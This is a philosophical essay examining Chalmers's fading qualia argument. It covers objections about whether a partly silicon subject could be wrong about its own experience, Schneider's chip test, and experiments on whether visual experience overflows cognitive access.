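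Suppose Dave can tell eight shades of red apart, and correctly judges that the two shades in each of the 28 possible pairs look different. Joe makes the same judgments. If the eight shades have merged into four in Joe's experience, two to each, he is wrong about 4 of the pairs. If they have merged into two groups of four, he is wrong about 12, and if they all look alike to him, he is wrong about all 28. Joe can therefore be systematically wrong about his experience even if all his direct beliefs are true.

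Vacchablogga suggests a different repair, assuming only that functional organization fixes a person's judgments about whether his experience has changed over time. A patient midway through the surgery would then wrongly judge that nothing had changed. But this repair depends on the patient's memory. If his memories of bright red have faded to pink along with his vision, he may be right that his present experience matches the one he remembers. Comparing two shades at the same moment avoids this complication.

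The 2003 account also makes it less clear that Joe is rational. He has a true belief about how the uniform looks to him, whose content comes from his experience of pale pink, and he also believes that it looks bright red. If his concept of bright red is the same as Dave's, these beliefs conflict, but he can't detect the conflict because his reasoning runs exactly as Dave's does, and Dave's corresponding beliefs agree. An opponent could say that rationality depends on whether a person's beliefs are consistent, as well as on how his reasoning functions. Joe would then not be fully rational, so premise 6, which concerns rational subjects, would not apply to him.

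### The paradox of phenomenal judgment

A zombie, in the philosopher's sense, is a physical duplicate of a conscious person that has no experience. Chalmers thinks that zombies are logically possible but that the laws of nature rule them out. His zombie twin would write the same books about consciousness, and a physical explanation of its writing would not involve experience. The same explanation would apply to Chalmers. In *The Conscious Mind*, he accepts that experience isn't needed to explain behaviour. He concedes that it seems very strange for this to be true even of our talk about experience, and perhaps even of our judgments about it. He calls this problem the paradox of phenomenal judgment.

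Searle thinks this consequence is absurd. He points out that, on Chalmers's view, Chalmers's consciousness plays no part in explaining why he wrote a book arguing that consciousness is irreducible. Searle holds instead that his being in pain explains his judgment that he is in pain. Chalmers replies that he is neutral about whether experience causes anything, and claims only that a complete explanation of behaviour need not mention it.

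The paradox affects how surprising we should find Joe. Many people would find him hard to believe because they assume that experiencing bright red makes us judge that we see it. Chalmers can't rely on this assumption, because he thinks we can explain the judgment without mentioning the experience, so he needs another reason to expect the judgment and the experience to agree.

Chalmers can appeal to the difference between logical and nomological possibility. A zombie only has to be logically possible, whereas Joe, the part-silicon subject, has to be possible under the actual laws of nature. Chalmers can therefore say that judgments about experience could have failed to match experience under different laws, but that they do match under the actual ones. Organizational invariance would explain the match, since it ties experience to the same organization that produces the judgments. However,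 a law that gave experience only to living tissue would also keep ordinary human judgments accurate, so Chalmers needs evidence that the connection extends beyond living tissue.

Searle can readily explain Joe's error. If pain normally causes the judgment that one is in pain, chips that produce the judgment without the pain bypass the judgment's normal cause. Someone who holds this view has less reason than Chalmers to expect a part-silicon subject's judgments to be accurate.

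The 2003 account, which Chalmers uses to answer an argument by the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, changes the problem again. In the version Chalmers considers, zombies would share our beliefs about experience and form them in the same way, but their beliefs would be false and unjustified, so ours would be unjustified too. Chalmers replies that zombies would not share our beliefs, because a zombie has no experience to fill the slot in its concept, which is therefore probably empty. If Robot has no experience, the same reasoning applies to it, which would explain Chalmers's earlier remark that there is nobody in there to be wrong.

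But this reply also implies that Joe's beliefs differ from Dave's. If Dave's direct beliefs get their content from his experience, so do Joe's, and Joe's beliefs change as his experience fades. Chalmers cannot use this account to defend Dave's knowledge of his own experience and then ignore it when he describes Joe's errors. He can still say that Joe is wrong about which shades look different to him and would stay wrong however carefully he looked.

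## Whether the part-silicon subject is a reliable judge of its experience

Joe's mistakes are evidence against absent qualia only if someone in Joe's position ought to be right about his own experience. Premise 6 therefore rests on a more general coherence premise, that a conscious, rational, undistracted subject is generally right about its own experience. Chalmers has to show that Joe is such a subject. If Joe is irrational, or if the way he forms beliefs about his experience is faulty, his mistakes might be no stranger than those of some real patients.

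### What Chalmers means by "rational"

Chalmers accepts that people can be badly wrong about their experience when the mechanisms that form their beliefs are impaired. Someone in that condition might believe that he is Napoleon, and could easily also be wrong about what he sees. The coherence premise covers only rational subjects whose mechanisms are working, and Chalmers gives several reasons for counting Joe as one. Joe talks sensibly, and the inferences that connect his beliefs are no weaker than other people's. He has no psychiatric disorder that biases his reasoning, and he does not confabulate (invent answers without intending to deceive). His cognitive mechanisms also work as well as Dave's, because he is Dave's functional isomorph.

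Joe, the part-silicon subject, is functionally isomorphic to Dave, so he will pass any test of reasoning that Dave passes. But such tests examine only how Joe's states lead to one another and to what he says. They don't compare his beliefs about his experience with the experience itself, so he could pass them all while believing he sees bright red and actually seeing pale pink.

The real people who come closest to Joe are those with Anton syndrome, who are blind but insist they can see. Macpherson (2010), in *A Disjunctive Theory of Introspection*, quotes an interview in which a doctor opened and shut a pair of scissors in front of a patient, then silently hid them under the table. When he asked what she could see of them, she described the handles and the part for cutting, and said she was seeing them. Chalmers replies that people who deny their blindness are not fully rational, and that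 Joe has none of their symptoms. Block (2023), in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, accepts that patients who deny a disability are irrational in some ways, but answers that a break between perception and thought does not require irrationality. Rationality mainly consists of reasoning, evaluating and deciding, and a person could do all of these well even if his thoughts no longer matched his experience.

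How closely these patients resemble Joe depends on what they experience. The usual explanation is that they have visual experiences, or something like vivid mental images, and mistake them for sight. They would then be wrong about whether they can see, but right that they are having visual experiences. Macpherson thinks it more likely that they have no visual experience and confabulate. She points to Charles Bonnet syndrome, in which blind people have detailed visual hallucinations. In one group of people with the syndrome, 82 per cent said they always knew at once that what they saw was unreal, so visual experiences alone do not make blind people believe that they can see. Sounds and leading questions also shaped what the patient with the scissors said she saw. If her visual experience had been changing in that way, she would probably have found it alarming.

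If Macpherson is right, some conscious people believe they have a whole kind of experience that they lack. Mogensen therefore thinks Chalmers has to explain why an unnoticed loss in Joe is so much harder to accept than Anton syndrome. Chalmers answers that people with Anton syndrome are impaired and Joe is not, so his answer depends heavily on what counts as an impairment.

### Block's objection

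Block points out that Chalmers's description of Joe as "suffering from no functional pathology" is ambiguous. An ordinary person's experience of pink normally enables him to judge that he is seeing something pink. Joe experiences pale pink but judges that he is seeing bright red, and he would deny that he was seeing pink. He is perfectly healthy if we consider only the causes and effects of his states and ignore what they feel like. But his introspection has failed, which is a serious pathology if we judge his health by whether his beliefs about his experience fit that experience.

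Chalmers needs the purely causal standard, and Block sees no neutral reason to prefer it. A functionalist could defend it by saying that a state's causal role determines what the state is, including how it feels. But the fading qualia argument is meant to persuade people who doubt this, so Chalmers cannot assume it when he declares Joe healthy. Block concludes that the argument begs the question.

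Block also considers that Chalmers might avoid the word "pathology" and list the conditions that make people unreliable about their experience, such as distraction and self-deception. If the list ends with "and anything else that makes introspection unreliable", Joe's condition belongs on it. If it contains only conditions familiar from daily life, Chalmers has to explain why Joe's condition is missing. Block thinks we should instead find out which mechanisms lead from experience to judgment, and that we can't do this by reflection alone.

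The choice of standard also affects how strong the coherence premise is. If everything that makes introspection unreliable counts as a pathology, the premise is almost certainly true but does not apply to Joe. If only causal abnormalities count, the premise applies to Joe but is much stronger. It implies that no change of material could separate an experience from the judgment about it as long as the causal pattern stayed the same. A defender of the biological view has no reason to grant this without evidence.

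Block's own clinical evidence is suggestive but incomplete. He describes anosognosia for hemiplegia, a condition in which people deny that one side of their body is paralysed. When a doctor tells them to raise the paralysed arm, they say they are moving it, although they can see that it is still. They seem not to appreciate their own visual experience. But Block notes that in the videos he has seen, nobody asks the patients whether they have an experience as of moving the arm. He also notes that these patients try to walk and fall over, since they are unaware of the paralysis in their leg. They are therefore not clear examples of people who reason well and are wrong only about their experience.

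Mogensen agrees that it begs the question to define pathology by functional organization. But he would not be surprised if someone repaired the argument, because something bizarre is plainly going on in Joe. One possible repair would drop the notion of pathology and appeal to past cases. On this version, whenever we have found a person badly wrong about his experience, we have also found something unusual in how his brain functions. Nothing is unusual in how Joe's brain functions, so we should not expect him to be badly wrong.

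Block answers this kind of reasoning using a theory he does not take very seriously. The anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff and the physicist Roger Penrose have proposed that consciousness depends on quantum processes in microtubules, tiny structures that help cells keep their shape. On their theory, Robot has no experience because its chips contain no microtubules, and Joe's experience is deficient because he has too few. Block thinks the theory's supporters could easily answer Chalmers. They could say that microtubule activity causes what people say about their experience in every case we know of, so we can't infer from these cases how accurate a subject would be if something else caused his words. Block would say the same about his own, vaguer suggestion that experience depends on something about our biology, perhaps the mixture of electrical and chemical signalling in neurons.

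Chalmers and Block both compare the case with the idea that the world has only just come into existence, with misleading traces of a past. Chalmers, discussing a similar failure to notice a change in experience, says we can describe such a failure without contradiction but should take it no more seriously than the suggestion that the world began five minutes ago. Block imagines texting himself that he has run out of milk. The text is good evidence that he used to have milk, but it is misleading if the world began a moment ago. He argues that the absurdity of this idea does not make it impossible.

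Chalmers can accept Block's point, since he claims only that a case like Joe's is very unlikely. A better objection is that we have no reason to suspect that the text is misleading, whereas we know that someone has interfered with Joe's brain. On the biological view, the surgeons have removed the material that produces the experience and kept the signals that lead Joe to report it. Joe's report is therefore more like a text from a phone that we know sends the same message whether or not there was any milk.

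### Why a rational subject might be wrong

Philosophers often imagine a brain in a vat, which scientists keep alive and supply with signals that give it the experiences of an ordinary life. Such a brain might believe it was watching basketball. It would be wrong about nearly everything around it, but its reasoning could be faultless, because its experience would give it good reason for its beliefs. If a rational subject can be so wrong about the world, it isn't obvious why it couldn't be just as wrong about its own experience.

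The brain in the vat has the same experience as a real spectator, and so has the same evidence about what is happening. But Joe does not seem to have the same evidence as Dave, because he is judging how a uniform looks to him, and the pale pink that would settle the question is part of his own mind. Macpherson considers a similar difference between hallucination and introspection. Someone who is hallucinating can have the same kind of experience to go on as someone who is seeing, but a zombie lacks the experiences that a conscious person has as evidence. She also worries that, since the zombie is just as convinced that it has this evidence, perhaps all that any of us can consult is our beliefs about our experience.

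Macpherson rejects that view. She holds that a conscious person can know he has experiences even if a zombie would make the same judgment, and that this knowledge does not depend on introspection being generally reliable. She considers knowledge of our own experience more secure than knowledge of the world.

Whether Joe is fully rational depends on how his experience can affect his judgments. If he can consult his pale pink experience as evidence, his belief contradicts that evidence, and it is doubtful that he is fully rational. If his experience can affect his judgments only through signals between parts of his brain, those signals are the same as Dave's, and Joe is no more to blame for his error than a brain in a vat is for its errors.

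Chalmers could accept that Joe is not fully rational in this sense and say that it makes no difference. It is still very hard to believe that a subject could reason perfectly well about everything else, attend closely to a pale pink experience, and insist that it is bright red. This reply is fair, but its force depends on the idea that we can judge our experience directly, so it is much less persuasive to someone who thinks introspection works through signals.

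### Schwitzgebel's introspection module

Schwitzgebel gives a simple model of how such signals could mislead Joe. It goes back to his *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge* (2010), and he applies it to the replacement series in two posts, from 2022 and 2024, both titled *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*.

Suppose the brain has an introspection module that forms judgments about what the person is experiencing. The module checks for an experience of red by sending a query to the visual areas at the back of the brain. If it receives a certain signal, it produces the judgment that there is an experience of red. Now suppose surgeons replace the visual areas with silicon and leave the module unchanged. The chips respond to every input exactly as the neurons would have, so they send the module the same signal.

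| Visual areas | Is there an experience of red? | Signal to the module | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Yes | Red | "I see red" |
| Chips, if silicon can support experience | Yes | Red | "I see red" |
| Chips, if silicon cannot support experience | No | Red | "I see red" |

The module cannot distinguish these situations. If silicon cannot support experience, we should expect the subject to be wrong, and Schwitzgebel says that "a perfectly good explanation beckons" for the error. He compares the subject to someone looking at a tree fifty feet away in good light, who can normally tell what colour it is. If the tree is red, but a device in between turns all the red light green, the viewer will say that the tree is green, and nobody would blame the viewer's reasoning.

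The model also explains the error about shades, which is the hardest of Joe's errors to excuse. If Dave's neurons send different signals for two shades of red, so do the chips that replace them. The module then produces the judgment that the shades look different, even if they look alike to Joe.

Schwitzgebel calls this a cartoon of introspection and doubts that the brain contains anything so neat. He thinks a more realistic account would lead to the same result, because whatever processes produce introspective judgments will receive the same inputs whether or not the chips support experience. His reasoning is plausible if introspection gathers information about a separate experience. It fits less well with the view that an introspective judgment contains the experience it is about, as in Chalmers's later account of direct phenomenal beliefs. But even on that account, a person can be wrong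 when comparing two experiences.

The surgeons might also replace the module itself. Schwitzgebel suggests that there may then be no introspection at all, at least if introspection has to be a conscious process. The silicon module would then produce a report without anyone having examined the experience.

The module offers an explanation for Joe's error, which removes one reason to doubt that anyone like him could exist. It does not show that such a person could exist, or that silicon lacks experience.

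### Why trust Joe if we do not trust Robot?

Schwitzgebel also argues that Chalmers has chosen an unsuitable premise for his audience. If the undecided readers Chalmers wants to persuade trusted Robot's reports, they would not need an argument, so they must think that a system could report vivid experience and be wrong. But if they doubt Robot's reports, it is unclear why they should be confident that systems only slightly different from Robot are right about their experience.

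Schwitzgebel picks two nearby systems in the series, I and J, with J slightly closer to Robot. He chooses them so that if Robot has no experience, we can reasonably assume that J has none either, but not that I has none. In the series of 100 stages, I might be stage 70 and J stage 75. Both report vivid red. A reader who doubts Robot's report should also doubt J's, since J too may have no experience. System I differs from J in only five per cent of its neurons, and Schwitzgebel asks why this reader should be confident that System I's report is correct.

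The reader trusts Dave but not Robot. He could extend his trust from Dave towards Robot, or his distrust from Robot towards Dave, and the series gives him no basis for deciding how far to go in either direction. Schwitzgebel grants that it would be more elegant to treat all the systems alike and say that each reports its experience correctly. But the argument is for people who suspect that nature is not so elegant here. He thinks a different argument supports much the same conclusion: if the universe contains many kinds of intelligent aliens, humans would be remarkably lucky to be among the few made of the right material.

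A theory on which introspection is infallible would not help. Its defenders will say that if Robot has no experience, it is not introspecting when it reports vivid red, because it has nothing to introspect. Schwitzgebel replies that we then have to ask whether I is introspecting or doing what Robot does.

The best answer to Schwitzgebel is that I is conscious and Robot is not. Chalmers's concession about Robot already depends on this difference, and Mogensen notes that the argument relies only on conscious individuals' ability to introspect. Alex Popescu made a similar point in a comment on Schwitzgebel's 2022 post, arguing that Chalmers's opponents already accept that the systems in the middle are conscious, so they should accept that these systems really introspect. Schwitzgebel replied that he had always thought Chalmers's whole position could fail because of its account of judgments about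 experience.

This answer removes the apparent inconsistency. The argument relies on a principle about conscious subjects, not on Joe's testimony, and a person can accept that principle while giving no weight to what Robot says. Whether the principle applies to I or J depends on whether that subject has any experience.

But the coherence premise already implies a large part of what organizational invariance claims. Every system in the series reports experience as vivid as Dave's. If the conscious ones are generally right, their experience must be roughly as vivid as they say. Within the series, then, silicon could remove experience completely but could not merely weaken it. People who wonder whether silicon weakens experience will not accept the premise just because it holds for humans.

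It is also unclear why being conscious should make Joe's judgments accurate. Consciousness gives him an experience to be right or wrong about, but his judgments would need some connection with that experience to match it. The patient with the scissors could hear her doctor, so she was conscious throughout the interview, yet this did not correct her beliefs about what she saw. In the introspection module, Joe's judgment depends on the signal from the chips, which is the same however vivid his experience is. Appealing to a law of nature that makes judgment and experience match would not help without evidence that the law extends beyond living tissue.

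The philosopher Michael Tye has defended a version of the argument that does not rely on the difference between Joe and Robot. According to Block, Tye finds it very implausible that even Robot could be completely wrong about its experience while remaining fully rational. This version is simpler, since it needs no intermediate subject, but Schwitzgebel's objection applies to it more directly, because someone who suspects that Robot has no experience already thinks it possible that Robot's reports are all false.

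### What identical reports can show

A short calculation shows why Joe's own reports are no help. Consider two hypotheses about him. Either his experience is still as vivid as Dave's, or it has dimmed. We ask him, and he says that it is vivid. The effect of this report on the odds is given by Bayes' rule:

new odds of dimming = old odds of dimming × (chance of the report if his experience has dimmed ÷ chance of the report if it has not)

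Suppose that Dave would give this answer 98 per cent of the time, since he occasionally jokes or mishears the question. Joe is Dave's functional isomorph, so he would also give it 98 per cent of the time, whether or not Joe's experience has dimmed. The fraction in brackets is therefore 0.98 divided by 0.98, which is 1. If we initially thought there was a 30 per cent chance that Joe's experience had dimmed, the odds were 3 to 7, and they remain 3 to 7 after he answers.

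Suppose, for comparison, that an ordinary patient has taken a drug that dims colour vision in 30 per cent of the people who take it. Suppose also that patients with normal colour vision say colours look normal 95 per cent of the time, and patients with dimmed colour vision say so only 10 per cent of the time. If this patient says colours look normal, the chance that his vision has dimmed falls from 30 per cent to about 4 per cent. His report is good evidence because he would probably have said something different if his vision had dimmed.

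Asking more questions of Joe, or of every other system in the series, does not help, because each answer is equally likely whether or not experience has dimmed. The reports therefore give us no reason to raise or lower our confidence that it has.

Chalmers partly recognizes this. He discusses a related experiment in which a switch transfers part of a person's processing from neurons to silicon and back. He writes that there would be no point in performing it because "we know what the result will be". He would report that nothing had changed. But he adds that he would become even more convinced that qualia depend on functional organization. If he knows in advance what he will report and judge whether or not qualia depend on functional organization, then doing so should not change his mind.

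Someone might object that Chalmers could rely on the experience itself as well as his judgments about it. On Macpherson's view of introspection, a person whose experience remained vivid could perhaps know that it was vivid. But he could not pass this knowledge on, because he would say the same things if his experience had dimmed. A person whose experience had dimmed would be just as sure that he knew it was vivid.

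None of this refutes premise 6, because the premise concerns how likely someone like Joe is before we ask him anything. Someone with strong grounds for the coherence premise would start with a probability far below 30 per cent, but those grounds cannot include the reports of the systems in the series.

### Schneider's chip test

In 2019 the philosopher Susan Schneider proposed a real experiment of this kind to test whether people who moved their minds from neurons to silicon would still have experiences. Udell and Schwitzgebel (2021) explain her two reasons for doubt in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*. Carbon and silicon differ chemically in ways that matter to life, so the difference might matter to consciousness too. The brain also does much of its most sophisticated work unconsciously, such as when an experienced driver handles a car, so chips might do equally sophisticated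 work without any experience.

In the chip test, doctors temporarily suppress the activity of one small region of a person's brain, and a chip takes over its work. The person then introspects and reports whether any experience is missing. If so, the procedure stops. Otherwise the doctors move on to another region. If chips eventually replace the whole brain and the person never notices a loss, Schneider concludes that the chips can support consciousness. She would not trust the reports of someone whose brain was already all silicon, but she would trust a person who had just received one chip, because neither intelligence nor consciousness is likely to vanish with one small part. Each chip has to be smaller than any region that is crucial according to a theory under consideration.

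Udell and Schwitzgebel object that the test ends with the kind of person whose reports Schneider distrusts. If an all-silicon person might wrongly claim to be conscious, someone whose brain is 90 per cent silicon might make the same mistake. Replacing the brain slowly does not prevent this, and they point out that gradual change sometimes makes an error easier to slide into. People already confident that silicon can be conscious do not need the test, and those who doubt it will also doubt that a partly silicon person introspects accurately, or at all.

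Udell and Schwitzgebel imagine doctors replacing a brain region that normally supports the experience of thirst with a chip that sends the rest of the brain the signals the region would have sent. When the introspection module sends its query, it gets the usual reply, and the patient sincerely says that he is still thirsty. Schneider had considered "sham" chips, designed to make the rest of the brain register an experience that is not there, but thought them unlikely and difficult to build. Udell and Schwitzgebel argue that if silicon cannot support experience, a chip meant only to copy what the region does will also mislead the patient, even though nobody intends to deceive him.

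Schneider expects chips to differ from neurons at the finest scale, so the patients in her test, unlike Joe in Chalmers's thought experiment, might notice a loss. If one of them reports a gap in his visual field, the chip must have affected the rest of his brain differently from the neurons it replaced, so the functional organization has changed as well as the material. Schneider allows that one such failure might be due to bad engineering, and would blame silicon only after a long series of failures. But even a long series might show only that silicon chips cannot do what neurons do, which is compatible with organizational invariance. If the patient notices nothing, the chip may support experience, or it may only be sending the right signals. We cannot learn from either result whether a perfect functional copy in silicon would be conscious.

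Udell and Schwitzgebel still see a more modest use for the test. Some theorists think consciousness depends on particular features of the brain's organization, such as signals that feed back to earlier stages of processing. A silicon brain built all at once might behave normally without having those features. Replacing one region at a time, and checking that each chip works properly with the neurons around it, could reveal a difference in organization that might be hard to detect from ordinary behaviour.

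## The evidence that experience and cognition go together

Joe's own reports cannot support premise 6, so its support must come from beings whose experience we already think we know something about. Chalmers believes there is plenty of such support. He writes that in every familiar case, conscious beings can generally judge their own experience accurately unless they are distracted or irrational. Joe would break this pattern, so Chalmers concludes that there is probably nobody like him. The strength of this conclusion depends on how well the pattern holds among ordinary people, and on whether a pattern in living brains is evidence about a brain that is half silicon.

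### The principle of structural coherence

The pattern is part of a wider one that Chalmers calls the principle of structural coherence in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995). The principle connects consciousness with what he calls awareness. Information is part of a system's awareness if it is directly available for controlling a wide range of behaviour, including speech in creatures that can talk. A driver who sees a red traffic light can brake, warn a passenger or take another road, so the colour of the light is part of his awareness. The name of the president usually is not, because he has to call it to mind before he can use it. Awareness in this sense is purely functional, so Joe, the part-silicon subject, has the same awareness as Dave.

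According to the principle of structural coherence, consciousness and awareness always occur together and have the same structure. For example, the colours we experience vary in hue, saturation and intensity, and the visual system also analyses light along three dimensions. The layout of the visual field matches a layout that the brain represents, and a more intense emotion has a greater effect on later processing.

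If the principle applies to every system, it rules Joe out directly. His visual system distinguishes as many shades of red as Dave's, and the shouting of the crowd affects his later processing just as much, so he must experience all those shades and hear a roar. This argument does not rely on Joe's beliefs about his experience, so it also works against an opponent who thinks Joe is too machine-like to have beliefs.

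The coherence premise concerns beliefs about experience. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers divides it into two principles. The reliability principle is that our judgments about our experience are mostly correct, and the detectability principle is that we can generally notice the experiences we have. He allows exceptions to both. A distracted person might mistake a loud noise for a pain, someone with a poor grasp of colour words might call a crimson experience maroon, and some experiences may pass too quickly for anyone to notice. He still thinks the principles hold far too often for this to be a coincidence.

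Chalmers admits that we have no "experience meter", so nobody can check these principles by measuring experience and comparing the result with what people say. Researchers who want to know what someone else is experiencing ask them, which assumes that the answer is reliable. Chalmers therefore traces the evidence back to his own case, where he finds that his experience and his awareness match in great detail.

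He also defends the reliability of people's judgments about their experience on the ground that researchers could not begin to develop a theory of consciousness if those judgments were generally wrong. This is a good reason to trust the people researchers study, but not to trust Joe, because a science of human consciousness could proceed even if part-silicon subjects were always wrong.

Blindsight shows how the lack of an independent measure of experience affects the evidence. People with this condition have damage to the visual cortex and say they see nothing in part of their visual field. But if an experimenter shines a red or green light there and has them guess its colour, they are right far more often than wrong. Chalmers denies that this is awareness without consciousness, because the information is not directly available to these people, who can use it only when prompted. He adds that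 such cases cannot count against a link between function and experience, because we infer the missing experience from the unusual way these people function. The same reasoning limits how much such cases can support the link, since researchers who use function to decide whether experience is present will find the two together whether or not they always are.

### Falling asleep, trilobites and dogs

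Chalmers accepts that experience often fades. It fades as we fall asleep, and it presumably becomes poorer as we go back along the line of descent from people to trilobites. A dog's experience of colour is also less rich than ours. Chalmers points out that functioning changes too in each case. A drowsy person does not believe that he is wide awake and having intense experiences, and a dog can't tell apart all the colours that a person can. Joe's experience, by contrast, is supposed to fade while his functioning stays the same.

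| Case | Material | Functioning | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling asleep | Neurons throughout | Declines | Fades |
| From people back to trilobites | Nerve cells throughout | Becomes simpler | Presumably fades |
| From human to canine colour vision | Nerve cells in both | Distinguishes fewer colours | Presumably less varied |
| From Dave to Joe | Silicon replaces neurons | Stays the same | In dispute |

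The table also shows why these cases are weak evidence about Joe. To find out whether material matters, we would need to change the material and keep the functioning the same. In the cases of sleep, trilobites and dogs, the functioning differs and the material stays the same. These cases show that experience can fade when functioning declines. Defenders of the biological view can accept this, because they think experience depends on organization as well as living tissue.

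The cases are not equally good evidence that experience and cognition go together. We attribute a poorer experience to a trilobite because its nervous system did less, and we infer what a dog sees from the colours it can distinguish. Both inferences assume a link between function and experience. Only falling asleep gives us something like first-hand evidence, but the brain's chemistry changes along with its functioning, so an opponent could attribute some of the change in experience to the chemistry.

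### Whether the pattern extends to Joe

Chalmers thinks we should treat the match between consciousness and awareness as a law of nature that applies to any system. He finds it easy to argue that consciousness requires awareness, since we have no evidence of experience without it. He finds it harder to show that awareness is enough for consciousness. He needs this half of the law because Joe has all of Dave's awareness but is supposed to lack much of the experience that Dave has.

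Chalmers has always been made of living tissue, so his evidence fits equally well with a law on which experience requires living tissue as well as awareness. He rejects such a law as needlessly complicated, and compares it to a version of Newton's third law in which every action has an equal and opposite reaction unless the objects are made of gold.

The opposing view is that our sample contains nothing like Joe. Suppose an electrician has only handled copper wire at room temperature. He finds that a wire's length and thickness always determine its electrical resistance, and he might conclude that this is true of every wire. But an iron wire of the same size has nearly six times the resistance. His observations were accurate and reflected a real law, but the law also involves the material, and he could not have discovered that from copper alone.

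Some laws, like Newton's, apply regardless of what things are made of, while others, like the law of resistance, depend on the material. We can't learn from observing living brains which kind of law connects awareness with experience. Suppose someone is 70 per cent confident that awareness alone is enough for experience and 30 per cent confident that experience also requires living tissue. Both hypotheses predict that healthy people's experience will match their awareness, so studying more healthy people should not change these levels of confidence.

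Chalmers suggests that without a law like his, the match between experience and awareness in his own case would be an extraordinary accident. His opponent also attributes the match to a law, but one that covers living brains and not chips. The human evidence therefore supports the coherence premise for people, and only an argument from simplicity extends it to Joe. Chalmers introduced the fading qualia argument partly because he wanted something more concrete than an appeal to simplicity.

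### Letters and rectangles

Even in healthy people, experience and cognition may match less closely than Chalmers supposes. The best-known evidence comes from experiments on how much people see in a brief glance. The classic study is the psychologist George Sperling's *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations*, published in 1960.

Sperling showed people a grid of letters, for example three rows of four, for a twentieth of a second. They said they could see all or almost all of the letters, but they could name only about four. Sperling suspected that they had taken in more letters than they could remember long enough to name. He compared his solution to a school exam, which can show how much a student knows by testing only part of it, as long as the student doesn't know the questions in advance. Just after the letters disappeared, he played a high, middle or low tone to tell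 people which row to report. They could then name all or nearly all the letters in that row.

Because the tone came after the letters had disappeared, participants could not have prepared for a particular row. If a person can name three of the four letters in whichever row the tone indicates, about nine of the twelve must still have been available when it sounded. According to Hanover College, which offers an online version of the experiment, the advantage disappears when the tone is delayed by about half a second.

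Landman and colleagues found a longer-lasting effect in 2003. Block describes their experiment in *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience* (2007). For half a second, people looked at a dot surrounded by eight rectangles. The screen went blank, and then eight rectangles appeared again with a line pointing to one of them. People had to say whether that rectangle had turned. The results showed that they were keeping track of about four rectangles. Someone who tracks four of the eight and guesses about the rest will be right about 75 per cent of the time.

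When the line appeared with the first set of rectangles, people could concentrate on the right one from the start, and their capacity rose to almost eight. In the crucial condition, the line appeared during the blank between the two sets. Capacity was then between six and seven, even when the line came a second and a half after the first rectangles disappeared. People had evidently kept information about most of the rectangles, and lost it when the new set appeared.

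Sligte and colleagues later used up to 32 figures. People could keep track of about 16 when the pointer came late in the blank, but only slightly more than four when it came with the second set. With practice, the advantage lasted up to four seconds. The store was not simply an afterimage in the eye, since a flash of light a second after the figures disappeared made no difference. A patterned image shown at that point reduced capacity to the lower level.

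### Whether experience exceeds access

These results show that the brain briefly holds more visual information than people can report, but not whether people experience all of it. Block thinks they do. He accepts people's reports that they saw almost every item, and concludes that experience has a larger capacity than the global workspace, which holds about four items at a time and makes them available for reasoning, decision and speech. On his view, experience "overflows" the workspace, so the brain mechanisms that produce experience must differ at least partly from those that give access to it.

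The neuroscientist Victor Lamme has proposed a mechanism that would fit this, called recurrent processing. Higher visual areas send signals back to lower ones, which send signals forward again, and this loop strengthens the original signal. According to his local recurrent processing theory, such loops within the visual areas are enough for experience, even if the information never reaches the workspace. Block notes that Lamme offers recurrent processing as a definition of consciousness that would make its study scientific, and that Lamme does not claim to have shown that the definition is correct.

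The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, who defends the global workspace theory, and his colleagues hold instead that people in these experiments experience only the letters that enter the workspace. The other letters could enter it if people attended to them, and people believe that they see all the letters because they know that they can look at any one they like. Block compares this alleged mistake to thinking that the refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever we look.

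Dehaene's group appeals to change blindness. In experiments on this effect, two versions of a photograph alternate with a blank screen between them, and people often fail to notice that a large object has changed, even after 50 repetitions. Block replies that people may see the object both times but fail to compare the two views. Daniel Simons and Ronald Rensink, who helped pioneer these experiments, later accepted that change blindness does not show that people see very little.

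Block also cites an experiment by Geoffrey Loftus and colleagues that did not ask people to report a selected part of what they saw. They flashed 12 dots on a grid of 25 squares and, after a pause, another 12, which left one square empty. People could find the empty square only when the two sets looked to them like a single grid. This is a good reason to take people's descriptions of their experience seriously, but it is weaker evidence that they experienced every dot, because an empty square is a single item and could have entered the workspace by itself.

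Chalmers has another explanation for Sperling's result. He defines awareness by what information is available, whether or not the person uses it. He suggests that all the letters were available at first, and that reading some of them made the others unavailable. If so, people could have experienced all the letters without any mismatch between experience and awareness. Block objects that this makes availability too broad. A person can also become conscious of a faint stimulus by shifting attention to it, but being able to do so doesn't mean he was already experiencing it. Chalmers requires the information to be directly available, which might exclude these cases, but he would have to explain what makes access direct without choosing a definition just because it gives the right answer.

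| Interpretation | What people experience | Are they right that they saw nearly everything? | Does experience match access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Nearly all the items | Yes | No, it exceeds what is in the workspace |
| Dehaene | Only the items in the workspace | No | Yes |
| Chalmers | Nearly all the items | Yes | Yes, if access includes what is directly available |

Block's interpretation weakens premise 6 less than it might seem to, because his subjects are right about their experience. He needs them to be right, since their reports are his evidence that they saw all the letters. They also experience more than they can report in detail, which is the opposite of Joe's case, where he reports more than he experiences.

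Overflow helps Chalmers's opponents less directly. If one part of the brain produces visual experience and another produces judgments about it, it is easier to see how surgery on the first part could leave the judgments unchanged. But Lamme's theory alone doesn't imply that Joe's experience would fade. Joe's chips send signals back and forth just as Dave's neurons do, so if these loops are enough for experience, Joe has all the experience Dave has. To conclude that Joe's experience fades, an opponent has to add that the loops must run through living tissue.

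Dehaene's interpretation is a more serious problem for premise 6. If he is right, healthy people who are paying attention to a display regularly overestimate how rich their experience of it is, which is the kind of mistake Joe makes. But an opponent who uses this example is relying on a theory on which experience depends on access to the workspace, and Robot, the all-silicon system, has the same access as Dave.

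None of these interpretations involves a change in experience without a change in function. The letters a person names affect his behaviour differently from the letters he loses. The experiments can therefore show that people are less accurate about their experience than Chalmers assumes, or that experience is less closely tied to access, but they can't show that a system's material matters to its experience.

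### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

To avoid relying on reports, researchers have run "no-report" experiments, in which they infer what people see from measures such as eye movements. Activity in the prefrontal cortex, an area important in the workspace theory, usually falls a good deal in these experiments. Supporters of sensory theories, such as Lamme's, take this as a sign that much of the activity came from reporting rather than experience. But people who do not have to report what they see may still be thinking about it, so a no-report experiment does not remove cognitive access.

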